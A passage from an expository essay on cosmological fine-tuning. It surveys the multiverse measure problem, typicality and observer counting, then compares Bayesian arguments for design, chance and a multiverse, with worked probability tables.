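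Because every universe in this model has a limited lifetime, Huang can weight each one by how long observers could exist in it. He counts this period, usually a few tens of billions of years, from when objects the size of the Milky Way's surroundings have collapsed until the combined energy of the constant and the field's potential becomes negative. He then calculates the probability that an observer at a random moment would find matter making up between 10 and 90 percent of the universe's energy, as it does now, at about 30 percent. The probability is 43 percent with a log-uniform prior on the axion's mass and 39 percent with a uniform prior. Three other choices of endpoint give between 31 and 48 percent.

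These results are much better for the multiverse than 0.5 percent, but they are for getting a share of matter within a broad range, not a constant as small as ours. Huang also varies only the three numbers that describe dark energy, and says that his argument doesn't explain why the underlying constant isn't enormously larger.

### Counting in an infinite multiverse

If eternal inflation produces infinitely many universes, there are infinitely many observers who measure a small constant and infinitely many who measure a large one. We then need a rule for comparing the two groups. Physicists call the choice of this rule the measure problem.

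The problem is that proportions in an infinite collection, unlike those in a finite one, can depend on the order in which we count. If we count the whole numbers in the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, and so on, half of them are even. If we instead take two odd numbers and then one even number, the list begins 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but now only a third of the list is even. We can get any proportion we like by changing the order.

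Counting universes in the order in which they form requires a clock for the whole multiverse, and relativity provides no single one. Even with an agreed clock, the result can depend on how we count. Suppose that the number of universes doubles every second, and that half of them are type A and half type B. Observers appear after 10 seconds in type A and after 20 seconds in type B. Whenever we stop counting, the type A universes with observers are those that formed at least 10 seconds earlier, while the type B universes with observers formed at least 20 seconds earlier, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many of type A. If we instead followed each universe to the end, there would be equal numbers of the two types.

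Barnes cites Jaynes's warning that probability applies to an infinite set only as the limit of a definite sequence of finite sets. An infinite multiverse doesn't come with such a sequence, so cosmologists have to supply one. Martel and colleagues admitted in a footnote that they had not thought through the case of infinite universes, and suggested counting astronomers per fixed amount of ordinary matter.

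In 2018, Barnes and his colleagues tested how much this choice matters by applying three measures to the same simulations and the same flat prior. The first counts observers per unit of matter. The second counts observers in a causal patch, the region from which light could ever reach a given path through space and time. The third counts observers in a causal diamond, the part of that patch that light from the start of the path could also have reached.

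| Measure | Median value measured by observers (ours = 1) | Observers who measure a value as small as ours |
|---|---|---|
| Per unit of matter | 45 to 59 | 1.9 to 2.5 percent |
| Causal patch | 0.07 to 0.34 | 86 to 93 percent |
| Causal diamond | 0.17 to 0.65 | 73 to 90 percent |

A larger constant brings the edge of the patch closer, so the patch contains less matter and fewer observers. Large constants therefore get less weight, which makes ours look larger than most instead of much smaller.

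Supporters of the causal measures base them on ideas about black holes and quantum gravity, not on the value of the constant. Sorini and colleagues find this motivation obscure. In our universe, galaxies on opposite sides of the sky can be too far apart for either to have affected the other, yet both could have observers. Sorini and colleagues think the causal measures wrongly leave out observers who live early, when the region being counted is small.

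### Who counts as an observer?

Even in a finite multiverse, physicists would still have to estimate how many observers each universe has. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* breaks this number into the number of protons per universe, the number of stars per proton and the number of observers per star. Physicists can estimate the first two, but the third depends heavily on assumptions about what life needs, so they use a substitute, such as the amount of matter in large galaxies or the total mass of stars.

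The choice of substitute affects the result, sometimes only slightly. The 2018 team tried three rules for when observers appear: 5 billion years after their star forms, in proportion to the stars still burning hydrogen, or in proportion to those stars' heavy elements, which planets need. With observers counted per unit of matter, between 1.9 and 2.5 percent of them measure a constant as small as ours, depending on the rule. Martel and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed their assumption about the smallest object that could support observers. If star clusters much smaller than galaxies can support them, observers can exist in universes with larger constants, and ours becomes less typical.

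Huang thinks counting observers is hopeless because it is unclear whether to count cosmologists, all human beings or everyone who has ever lived, so he counts time instead. But his rule is also a choice, because it gives a universe with one inhabited planet the same weight as a universe with billions, if both remain habitable for equally long.

Some observers might not have evolved. In a universe that expands for ever, random fluctuations would eventually produce Boltzmann brains, which float in empty space. Janssen notes that the simplest way of counting would make them far more numerous than ordinary observers. Barnes regards this as a failed prediction, because a theory under which almost all observers are Boltzmann brains makes it very improbable that we would observe anything but empty space. A measure has to avoid this result, and cosmologists often reject measures that don't.

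### Do we have to be typical?

The formula gives the fraction of observers who measure each value. To predict what we will measure, we also need typicality, the assumption that we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from observers like us. Alexander Vilenkin called this the principle of mediocrity in 1995, and the Self-Sampling rule is a version of it.

James Hartle and Mark Srednicki objected in 2007 that no process chose us at random. Suppose one theory of how life develops predicts that enormous numbers of intelligent beings live in Jupiter's atmosphere, and another predicts none. If the first theory were true, humans would be very atypical of intelligent life in the solar system, but it would be absurd to reject the theory for that reason without looking at Jupiter. In their view, anyone who favours theories that make us typical is adding a preference to the prior and should say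 so.

The example is persuasive partly because we know that we live on Earth, so the beings on Jupiter are not people we might have been. The case is less clear for observers in other universes whose situation, as far as they can tell, is just like ours until they measure the constant. If a theory predicts that only one such observer in a billion will measure a value like ours, our result seems to count against the theory.

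Also in 2007, Lee Smolin objected that typicality has no definite meaning until we say which group we should be typical of, and that different groups lead to different predictions. In Weinberg's calculation, the group contains universes that differ from ours only in the cosmological constant. If the unevenness of the early universe can vary too, galaxies can form with a much larger constant, so the prediction also depends on the prior for the unevenness.

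Barnes thinks typicality is only a rule of thumb, and that we should compare theories by how probable they make the value we measured. For example, suppose two theories predict a constant with bell-shaped distributions, one ten times as wide as the other. If our value is at the peak of the wide distribution and two standard deviations from the peak of the narrow one, we are more typical under the theory with the wide distribution. But the narrow distribution is still about 1.35 times as high at our value, so the measurement slightly favours the theory that makes us less typical. On this approach, the 0.5 percent figure from Sorini and colleagues doesn't refute the multiverse unless some rival theory makes our value more probable.

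### Choosing the assumptions to fit the data

Simon Friederich argued in 2021 that the freedom to choose a proxy for observers and a measure makes such predictions untrustworthy. Physicists know the value they are trying to explain, so they may unintentionally choose assumptions that produce it. In the 2018 simulations, changing the measure moved the result from about 2 percent to about 90 percent. Choosing the causal patch because of this result would be tailoring the hypothesis to the data.

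Huang's paper illustrates the risk. He proposes counting an anthropic argument as unhelpful if its predictions conflict with the observed similarity between the densities of matter and dark energy. This test rejects theories that conflict with observation, which is normal science, but it also rejects ways of weighting observers that lead to such conflicts. A weighting kept because it agrees with the observation gets no further support from that agreement.

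The danger of tailoring a measure to fit the data is smaller if physicists fix the measure for one constant and then apply it to others. *Axiverse Lampposts* (2026) uses the causal patch measure to predict the amount of dark matter, which was not part of the original dispute over the cosmological constant. Several successes with one measure would be hard to attribute to tailoring, although each calculation would still need its own prior and its own assumptions about observers.

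More precise measurements of the expansion could also test Huang's published model, which implies that dark energy is weakening and that the change speeds up in a particular way. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a mismatch as large as the one in current data less than 1 percent of the time. The data also slightly favour the accelerating change over a slower one. If new measurements rule out this pattern, they will count against the combination of axion, prior and weighting, but they won't show which of the three is wrong.

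## Is fine-tuning evidence for a designer, and how does design compare with a multiverse?

Physicists can at least try to calculate what observers in a multiverse would measure. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a designer would choose the constants of physics, so the case for design depends on a judgement about what a designer would want. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is in a position to make that judgement.

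### The Bayesian argument for design

Richard Swinburne, Robin Collins and Luke Barnes have each argued that a life-permitting universe is much more probable if God exists than if it arose by chance. Swinburne claims that, in a universe that obeys natural laws, human bodies would be very improbable without God but not very improbable with God. He doesn't think this argument alone makes God's existence probable. He calls an argument "C-inductive" if it raises the probability of its conclusion, and he combines many such arguments into a larger case.

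Collins compares theism with the hypothesis of a single universe that has no supernatural cause. He points out that people believed in God long before anyone knew about fine-tuning, and for other reasons. Theism is therefore not tailored to the evidence, unlike the hypothesis that a die was loaded to give exactly the run of rolls observed.

Barnes gives the most explicit numbers. He puts the likelihood on chance below 10⁻¹³⁶, and claims only that the likelihood on theism, the view that God exists, is "not vanishingly small". He tries to keep the comparison fair by asking what constants we should expect on each hypothesis, given the known laws.

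Physics helps us estimate how probable life is if the parameters arose by chance, but not how probable it is if they were designed. Swinburne sometimes sets the probability of life, if God exists, at 1/2 to reflect our ignorance of God's intentions. Norton would object that this turns a lack of evidence into a definite probability.

### Can we say what a designer would do?

Doubts about inferring a designer go back at least to John Venn in 1866 and John Maynard Keynes in 1921. Sober argues that we recognise design by relying on what we know about human designers, so the less a designer resembles a human being, the less we can infer. We suspect a poker dealer who deals himself three royal flushes in a row because we know which hands win and what cheats want. We have no similar knowledge of beings that make universes.

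The philosopher Jan Narveson argues that a super-creator could have made any universe at all. He also thinks many believers are inconsistent, because they say we can't understand God's purposes when asked why God allows suffering, but are confident that God would want life.

Neil Manson adds that an all-powerful being would have an enormous number of options. God could create minds without bodies, keep living things alive by miracle in a universe with hostile laws, or create nothing. If we have no reason to expect one option more than another, the probability of a fine-tuned, life-permitting universe is the number of ways to make one divided by the total number of options. Manson thinks we have no idea how large that total is.

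The philosopher Michael Rota replies that the argument for design doesn't require life to be probable given design. If the probability of life were one in a billion given design and 10⁻³⁰ given chance, the evidence would favour design by 10²¹ to 1. Hawthorne and Isaacs (2018), in *Fine-tuning Fine-tuning*, call the argument from fine-tuning to God straightforwardly legitimate. They take 1 in 10¹²⁰ as a convenient figure for the probability of life given chance, and think that anyone with ordinary uncertainty about what God wants should consider life far more probable than that if God exists.

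Manson answers that an unknown probability, unlike a small one, can't be compared with 10⁻³⁰. If we can't say how probable life would be on design, we can't say it would be more probable than on chance. Donahue (2024), in *Divine psychology and cosmic fine-tuning*, agrees that a tiny probability on chance isn't enough. Your chance of winning a lottery is tiny, but this doesn't show you would be more likely to win if God existed, because we have no reason to think God wants you in particular to win.

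The lottery example shows that the inference isn't automatic, but Hawthorne and Isaacs can still appeal to the way probabilities combine. Suppose you are 99 percent sure that a designer would have no interest in life. You give the other 1 percent to the view that there is one chance in ten million that a designer would want life. The likelihood on design is then at least:

0.01 × 10⁻⁷ = 10⁻⁹

To get a likelihood as low as 10⁻³⁰, you would have to be almost certain that a designer would not want life. Sceptics who say they know nothing about designers can hardly be certain of that.

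A sceptic can refuse to assign a probability to life given design. If that probability could be anything from 0 to 1, the likelihood ratio could be anything from 0 to 10³⁰, and the existence of life doesn't favour either hypothesis. This position is consistent, and it resembles Norton's view of the constants themselves.

Defenders of design who average over unlikely views about designers also have to average over unlikely views about physics. A one-in-a-million possibility of undiscovered laws that favour life was enough to raise the likelihood under chance to 10⁻⁷. That is a hundred times Rota's one in a billion for design, so the evidence would now favour chance.

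Barnes thinks sceptics need a rule for deciding when a probability is unknowable, since probability is meant to handle ordinary uncertainty. He also points out that the full form of Bayes' theorem adds up the contributions of all rival hypotheses. If one contribution is unknowable, so is the final probability of every hypothesis, whatever the evidence. But the odds between two hypotheses don't depend on a third, so a sceptic can leave design out and still compare chance with a multiverse.

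### The stars and the creed

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Barnes test the sceptics' view by imagining that the stars moved to spell out the Nicene Creed, an early statement of Christian belief. Nearly everyone would count this as evidence for God. But if God's mind is too strange for us to say whether God would create life, it is presumably also too strange for us to say whether God would write in the sky. Roger White concludes more generally that if we had no idea what such a being would prefer, nothing it did could be evidence that it exists.

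Manson replies that someone can be ignorant of some of God's wishes but know others. Donahue thinks this depends on the reason for the ignorance. Manson has also argued that God's mind is so different from ours that we can't judge what God would create, and that reason also applies to messages in the stars. Still, Donahue accepts that the test doesn't show how probable life is given design. Even if the sceptics' arguments fail, the probability might be extremely small.

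A text in a human language would have an obvious purpose, to tell people something, and believers have long held that God reveals himself to people. They have also long held that God wanted living things, but they formed this belief already knowing that living things existed. This makes it harder to treat the belief as an independent prediction.

### Reasons for making a universe

Barnes tries to set a lower limit on the likelihood that God would make a life-permitting universe. Suppose there are n equally probable reasons for God to make a universe, and one of them is to create physical life. If none of the others would lead to life even as a by-product, the likelihood is 1/n. It would be as low as 10⁻¹³⁶ only if there were 10¹³⁶ equally plausible reasons, which Barnes doubts.

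Donahue objects that a designer could have infinitely many possible reasons for choosing the parameters. A designer might want black holes, exactly three electrons, or a cosmological constant just outside the life-permitting range. Philip Goff makes a similar point about the strong nuclear force, whose strength by one measure is 0.007. If a strength of 0.009 would lead to exactly 10⁸⁰ neutrons, then 0.009 is fine-tuned for that number of neutrons, and a designer could have wanted that number.

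A designer's infinitely many possible reasons can't all be equally probable, just as the possible values of a constant with no upper limit can't, so some reasons must get more probability than others. Barnes would favour the simpler and more plausible ones. Donahue replies that a designer's wanting black holes takes no longer to describe than its wanting life, and that wanting life may seem more plausible only because we are alive.

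Rota responds by appealing to value. He argues that thinking, embodied beings are a great good, unlike a universe containing three iron atoms. If we can see a powerful reason for someone to do something, and no comparable reason against it, we should give a non-negligible probability to their doing it. Donahue adopts this argument.

The design argument seems to require that some things are objectively valuable, which many philosophers deny. Donahue answers that it needs only some chance that they are. If the probability of objective value is one in a billion, and the probability that a designer would then create life is also one in a billion, the product is 10⁻¹⁸, which is still 10¹² times as large as 10⁻³⁰.

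But a designer might recognise what is valuable and prefer iron atoms anyway. Donahue replies with another imaginary discovery, in which the first thousand digits of π appear in the cosmic microwave background. We would infer that an intelligent being was responsible without worrying about whether it cared for mathematics. However, the digits would be a good way to send a message to anyone who knows mathematics, which makes the inference natural. The example shows that we can sometimes recognise the work of an unfamiliar mind, but it gives less support to the claim that such a mind would value what we value.

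Paul Draper argued in 2004 that moral value may count against design as well as for it. If animal suffering, for example, made the total value of our universe negative, a good designer would have a reason not to create it. Donahue says we can't judge the total, so for all we know the good outweighs the bad. But if we know so little about the value of the universe, it is harder to claim that we can see a powerful reason to create it. This is close to Narveson's complaint. Critics who cite suffering as evidence against God face a similar problem, because they too have to say what God would probably do.

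### Would God need a fine-tuned universe?

These arguments look stronger if the designer is the God of traditional theism, who is perfectly good by definition. Collins argues that a good God would have reason to create conscious beings because they add to the moral and aesthetic value of reality. Manson replies that if God already has infinite value, adding a finite amount doesn't increase the total, so God has no reason to create anything.

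Donahue compares this to the whole numbers and the even numbers. Both sets are infinite and mathematicians count them as the same size, but the whole numbers include all the even numbers and more. A world containing God and people includes something that a world containing only God lacks. Donahue adds that God might create people for their own sake, without wanting to increase the total value. The second reply is more convincing because generous people often act for someone's benefit without thinking about total value.

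A reason to create conscious beings isn't necessarily a reason to fine-tune the constants. In our universe, as far as we know, minds require something as complex as a brain, and brains require atoms larger than hydrogen. But Sinhababu (2016) argues in *Divine Fine-Tuning vs. Electrons in Love* that God could have chosen different psychophysical laws, the laws that connect minds with physical things. Under some such laws, protons and electrons would have minds, feel each other's attraction and fall in love when they formed a hydrogen atom. A universe with those laws could have conscious beings without any complex chemistry.

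Donahue responds by treating the actual psychophysical laws as given and asking only which constants we should expect. He compares this to a fingerprint on a murder weapon. Nobody can say how probable it was that the print would be at that exact spot, but the spot is just as improbable if the defendant is innocent, so the fact that the print is the defendant's is still strong evidence of guilt.

This works only if our psychophysical laws are no less probable on design than on chance. Sinhababu thinks they are less probable, since a God who wanted minds would prefer laws that made minds easy to produce. Donahue replies that a world in which everything could think might be chaotic, and that we can't tell whether it would be better than ours. If Sinhababu is right, the argument for design is weaker. For example, if our psychophysical laws were a thousand times less probable on design than on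 chance, the likelihood ratio in favor of design would fall by a factor of a thousand. A ratio of 10²¹ would fall to 10¹⁸ and still strongly favor design, but a ratio of 50 would fall to 0.05 and favor chance.

### Defining the designer as one who wants life

Jason Waller avoids asking what a designer would want by changing the hypothesis. He says we should test the claim that there is a god-like being who wanted intelligent life to evolve, just as detectives consider the hypothesis that Smith committed the murder, rather than the hypothesis that Smith did something at the scene of the crime.

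If the designer is also powerful enough, the likelihood of a life-permitting universe is now 1. But the narrower hypothesis has a lower prior, as Donahue points out:

P(designer who wants life) = P(designer) × P(wants life, if there is a designer)

Suppose that a designer has a prior probability of 0.01 and that the probability that it would want life is one in a billion. The broad hypothesis, that there is a designer, has a prior of 0.01 and a likelihood of 10⁻⁹, while the narrow hypothesis, that there is a designer who wants life, has a prior of 10⁻¹¹ and a likelihood of 1. The product is 10⁻¹¹ in both cases, so the final probability that a designer made a life-permitting universe is the same. If the probability that a designer would want life is unknowable, the prior of the narrow hypothesis is unknowable too.

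The detectives' hypothesis has a reasonable prior because people do commit murders, and Smith may have had a motive. Waller's hypothesis needs similar independent support, and so does the multiverse hypothesis. It has a likelihood close to 1 only if it includes varying constants and enough universes, and including these features lowers its prior.

### What may we count towards the priors?

Swinburne argues that traditional theism deserves a substantial prior because it is a simple hypothesis, namely that there is one person who is eternal, omnipotent, omniscient, perfectly free and perfectly good. He thinks unlimited power is simpler than power with a particular limit, because the limit would need an explanation. Supporters of a multiverse can similarly argue that a short set of laws generating every possible value of a constant is simpler than laws that single out one value. Simplicity may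 therefore help both hypotheses, and philosophers have no agreed way to convert it into a probability.

Other evidence could also support the priors, but much of it implies that life exists, so the imaginary reasoner who is unaware of being alive can't use it. Monton (2006), in *God, Fine-Tuning, and the Problem of Old Evidence*, uses this reasoner in a version of the design argument that he considers stronger than any other in the literature. But he argues that a person can have reasonable opinions on which the argument doesn't raise their probability that God exists.

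Juhl warns defenders of design against counting life as evidence twice. His example is a prosecutor who uses fingerprints on a weapon to persuade the jury to take a suspect seriously, and then uses the same fingerprints to argue that the suspect is guilty.

Juhl thinks that supporters of a multiverse face the same problem. For a reasonable prior, they need evidence from physics, and all of that evidence comes from this universe, so it implies that a life-permitting universe exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Juhl suspects that no one can justify a substantial prior for a multiverse without using this fact, and that using it again in the fine-tuning argument would be double counting.

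Both sides can avoid double counting by using the evidence in stages. For any hypothesis H:

P(life and other evidence | H) = P(life | H) × P(other evidence | life, H)

The last factor measures only what the other evidence adds once we know that life exists. For example, we could not have predicted all the details of the microwave background that inflation predicted just by knowing that the universe permits life. Those details can therefore support inflation, and perhaps indirectly a multiverse, without counting life twice. Reports of miracles can enter the calculation for God in the same way, as can suffering, which may lower the result.

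This answers Juhl's objection in principle, but it leaves less evidence than people may expect. The microwave background supports inflation, but it doesn't confirm that the constants vary across a multiverse. The most familiar evidence for God has to come after the existence of life, and its value depends on how well each hypothesis predicts it.

### Chance, design and a multiverse compared

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The prior probability is 0.98 for chance and 0.01 each for design and a multiverse. For now, "design" means a designer who makes a single universe, and "multiverse" means many universes with no designer, so the three hypotheses exclude one another. The evidence is that our universe permits life.

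In case (a), the likelihoods are 10⁻³⁰ on chance, 10⁻⁹ on design and 1 on a multiverse. We multiply each prior by its likelihood:

- Chance: 0.98 × 10⁻³⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁰
- Design: 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹
- Multiverse: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Dividing each product by their total gives the final probabilities. The table shows these for case (a) and for two other cases that each change one likelihood.

| Case | Likelihoods (chance, design, multiverse) | Chance | Design | Multiverse |
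|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Other universes count | 10⁻³⁰, 10⁻⁹, 1 | 10⁻²⁸ | 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 |
| (b) Other universes don't help this one | 10⁻³⁰, 10⁻⁹, 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | almost 1 | 10⁻²¹ |
| (c) Log-uniform prior over the constant | 0.02, 10⁻⁹, 1 | 66 percent | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 34 percent |

In case (a), the multiverse is a billion times as probable as design, because it makes a life-permitting universe certain, whereas Rota's cautious figure makes one very improbable given design. If that probability were instead Swinburne's 1/2, the multiverse would have a probability of 67 percent and design 33 percent.

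Case (b) assumes that the multiverse argument commits the inverse gambler's fallacy. Other universes then don't make this one any more likely to be habitable, so the multiverse does no better than chance, and design comes out most probable even though the likelihood on design is only one in a billion. That estimate also has to be justified. If Manson is right that the likelihood on design is unknown, we can compare only chance and the multiverse, and the odds between them stay at the initial 98 to 1. If we allow for undiscovered laws that raise the likelihood on chance to 10⁻⁷, chance would be about 10,000 times as probable as design.

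In case (c), the disputed premise is the prior over parameters. A log-uniform prior over the Higgs value gives a likelihood of 0.02, which leaves chance with about two thirds of the probability. If we also assume that other universes don't make this one more likely to permit life, chance has 99 percent. But with log-uniform priors over five constants instead of one, the combined likelihood is 1 in 90,000. If the other likelihoods stay as they are in case (c), chance falls to about 0.1 percent and the multiverse has nearly all the rest.

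The priors over hypotheses matter much less than the likelihoods in cases (a) and (b). In case (a), design would need a prior a billion times as large as the multiverse's to end up as probable. The priors matter a great deal in case (c), where chance would have a probability of about 95 percent if the multiverse's prior were 0.001 instead of 0.01.

The table uses only the fact that the universe permits life, and further facts could change the odds. The physicist Sean Carroll argues that the early universe was far more orderly than life requires, and that a designer who wants life would have no reason to make it so. Barnes replies that chance doesn't explain the extra order either, so the order favours neither hypothesis. He also suggests that a designer might have wanted the beautiful night sky that such order makes possible, though this requires a further assumption about the designer. The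 multiverse hypothesis can be tested in a similar way, because observers in a multiverse should typically see no more tuning than their existence requires.

### A designer of many universes

Design and a multiverse don't exclude each other, since a designer could create many universes. Suppose that, in case (a), we move a tenth of the prior for design to a designer who makes a multiverse. This hypothesis has a prior of 0.001 and a likelihood of 1, so the product of the two is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for a multiverse without a designer. Design in either form then has a probability of about 9 percent, instead of one in a billion.

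Both of these kinds of multiverse make a life-permitting universe certain, so observing one doesn't change the 10 to 1 odds between them. So even a strong argument from fine-tuning to a multiverse isn't an argument against design, although it removes one reason to believe in a designer.

Barnes likewise holds that a multiverse is "not directly in competition with theism". If physicists developed a convincing multiverse theory, he would ask whether we should expect a life-permitting multiverse if nothing exists beyond the natural world. The theory might have parameters that also needed special values for any of its universes to contain life. If only one in 10¹² of the possible multiverses contained a habitable universe, the likelihood on a multiverse in case (a) would fall from 1 to 10⁻¹², and the likelihood on design would be 1,000 times higher. Nobody knows the right figure, because there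 is no standard multiverse theory whose parameters physicists could vary.

### Landsman's case against both

In *The Fine-Tuning Argument*, Landsman (2015) concludes that fine-tuning supports neither design nor a multiverse. He allows that people may have other reasons for believing in them, such as religion for design, or inflation and string theory for a multiverse.

His main objection to design is that the argument works only if life is special. Life-permitting constants seem significant because we have already picked out life, just as a run of sixes seems significant because we have already picked out six. He thinks the inference to a creator depends entirely on this assumption. People who accept it would infer a creator even if every possible value of the constants permitted life, and he thinks their case would then be stronger, since a benevolent creator would prefer a universe in which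 life arises easily.

Landsman is right that the argument needs a reason to connect a designer with life, which is the issue in the dispute about the likelihood on design. But a Bayesian argument can't rest on that connection alone. If every possible value of the constants permitted life, the likelihood on chance would be 1, and life-permitting constants could not favour a designer over chance, however much a designer valued life.

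He also argues that the design argument undermines itself. Let D stand for design and L for the existence of life, and suppose that life is at least as probable as not if there is a designer. Then P(D and not L) is no greater than P(D and L), so:

P(D) = P(D and L) + P(D and not L) ≤ 2 × P(D and L) ≤ 2 × P(L)

According to the fine-tuning argument, life is improbable on chance. The overall probability of life, P(L), also includes the contribution from design, so it need not be negligible. With a prior of 0.01 for design and a likelihood of 1/2, P(L) is at least 0.005, even if the likelihood on chance is 10⁻³⁰. With that likelihood on design, a negligible P(L) would imply a negligible prior for design, because P(D) ≤ P(L)/P(L|D). But here the inequality only limits P(D) to about 0.01, which is consistent with the assumed prior.

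Landsman agrees that inferring a multiverse from fine-tuning commits the inverse gambler's fallacy. He considers it unwarranted to add the hypothesis that any universe with the same properties as ours counts as ours. But the theorems of Isaacs and colleagues don't use that hypothesis, so a critic would have to reject one of the assumptions they do use.

He also follows the philosopher Hugh Mellor, who argued in 2002 that a multiverse makes our existence more puzzling. If a prisoner survives a firing squad and learns that marksmen at many other executions hit their targets, his own survival should seem stranger. This would be true if he learned something new from the other executions about how rarely marksmen miss. But in the simple model of a multiverse, the probability that a universe permits life is the same however many universes there are, so adding universes doesn't make ours more improbable.

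Landsman thinks that fine-tuning needs no special explanation, because life has adapted to the universe and not the other way round. He quotes a joke by the philosopher John Earman about mud worms who are amazed to discover that they could not survive if mud conducted heat slightly differently. The joke is a good warning against assuming that all life must resemble ours. But adaptation requires something that can already reproduce, as mud worms can. Nothing could adapt in a universe that collapses within a second or contains only a thin gas of hydrogen and helium.

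He also suspects that the constants could not have been different. Mathematicians have found it very difficult to construct the theories of particle physics rigorously, and he suggests that such a theory may exist only for certain values of its constants. For example, one simple theory of a single field seems to be consistent in four dimensions only if the field does not interact with itself. If something similar fixed all the constants, as Einstein hoped, there would be no range of possible values to put a prior over. Barnes replies that his Big Question would remain, because we could still ask why the universe has those laws instead of others that rule out life.
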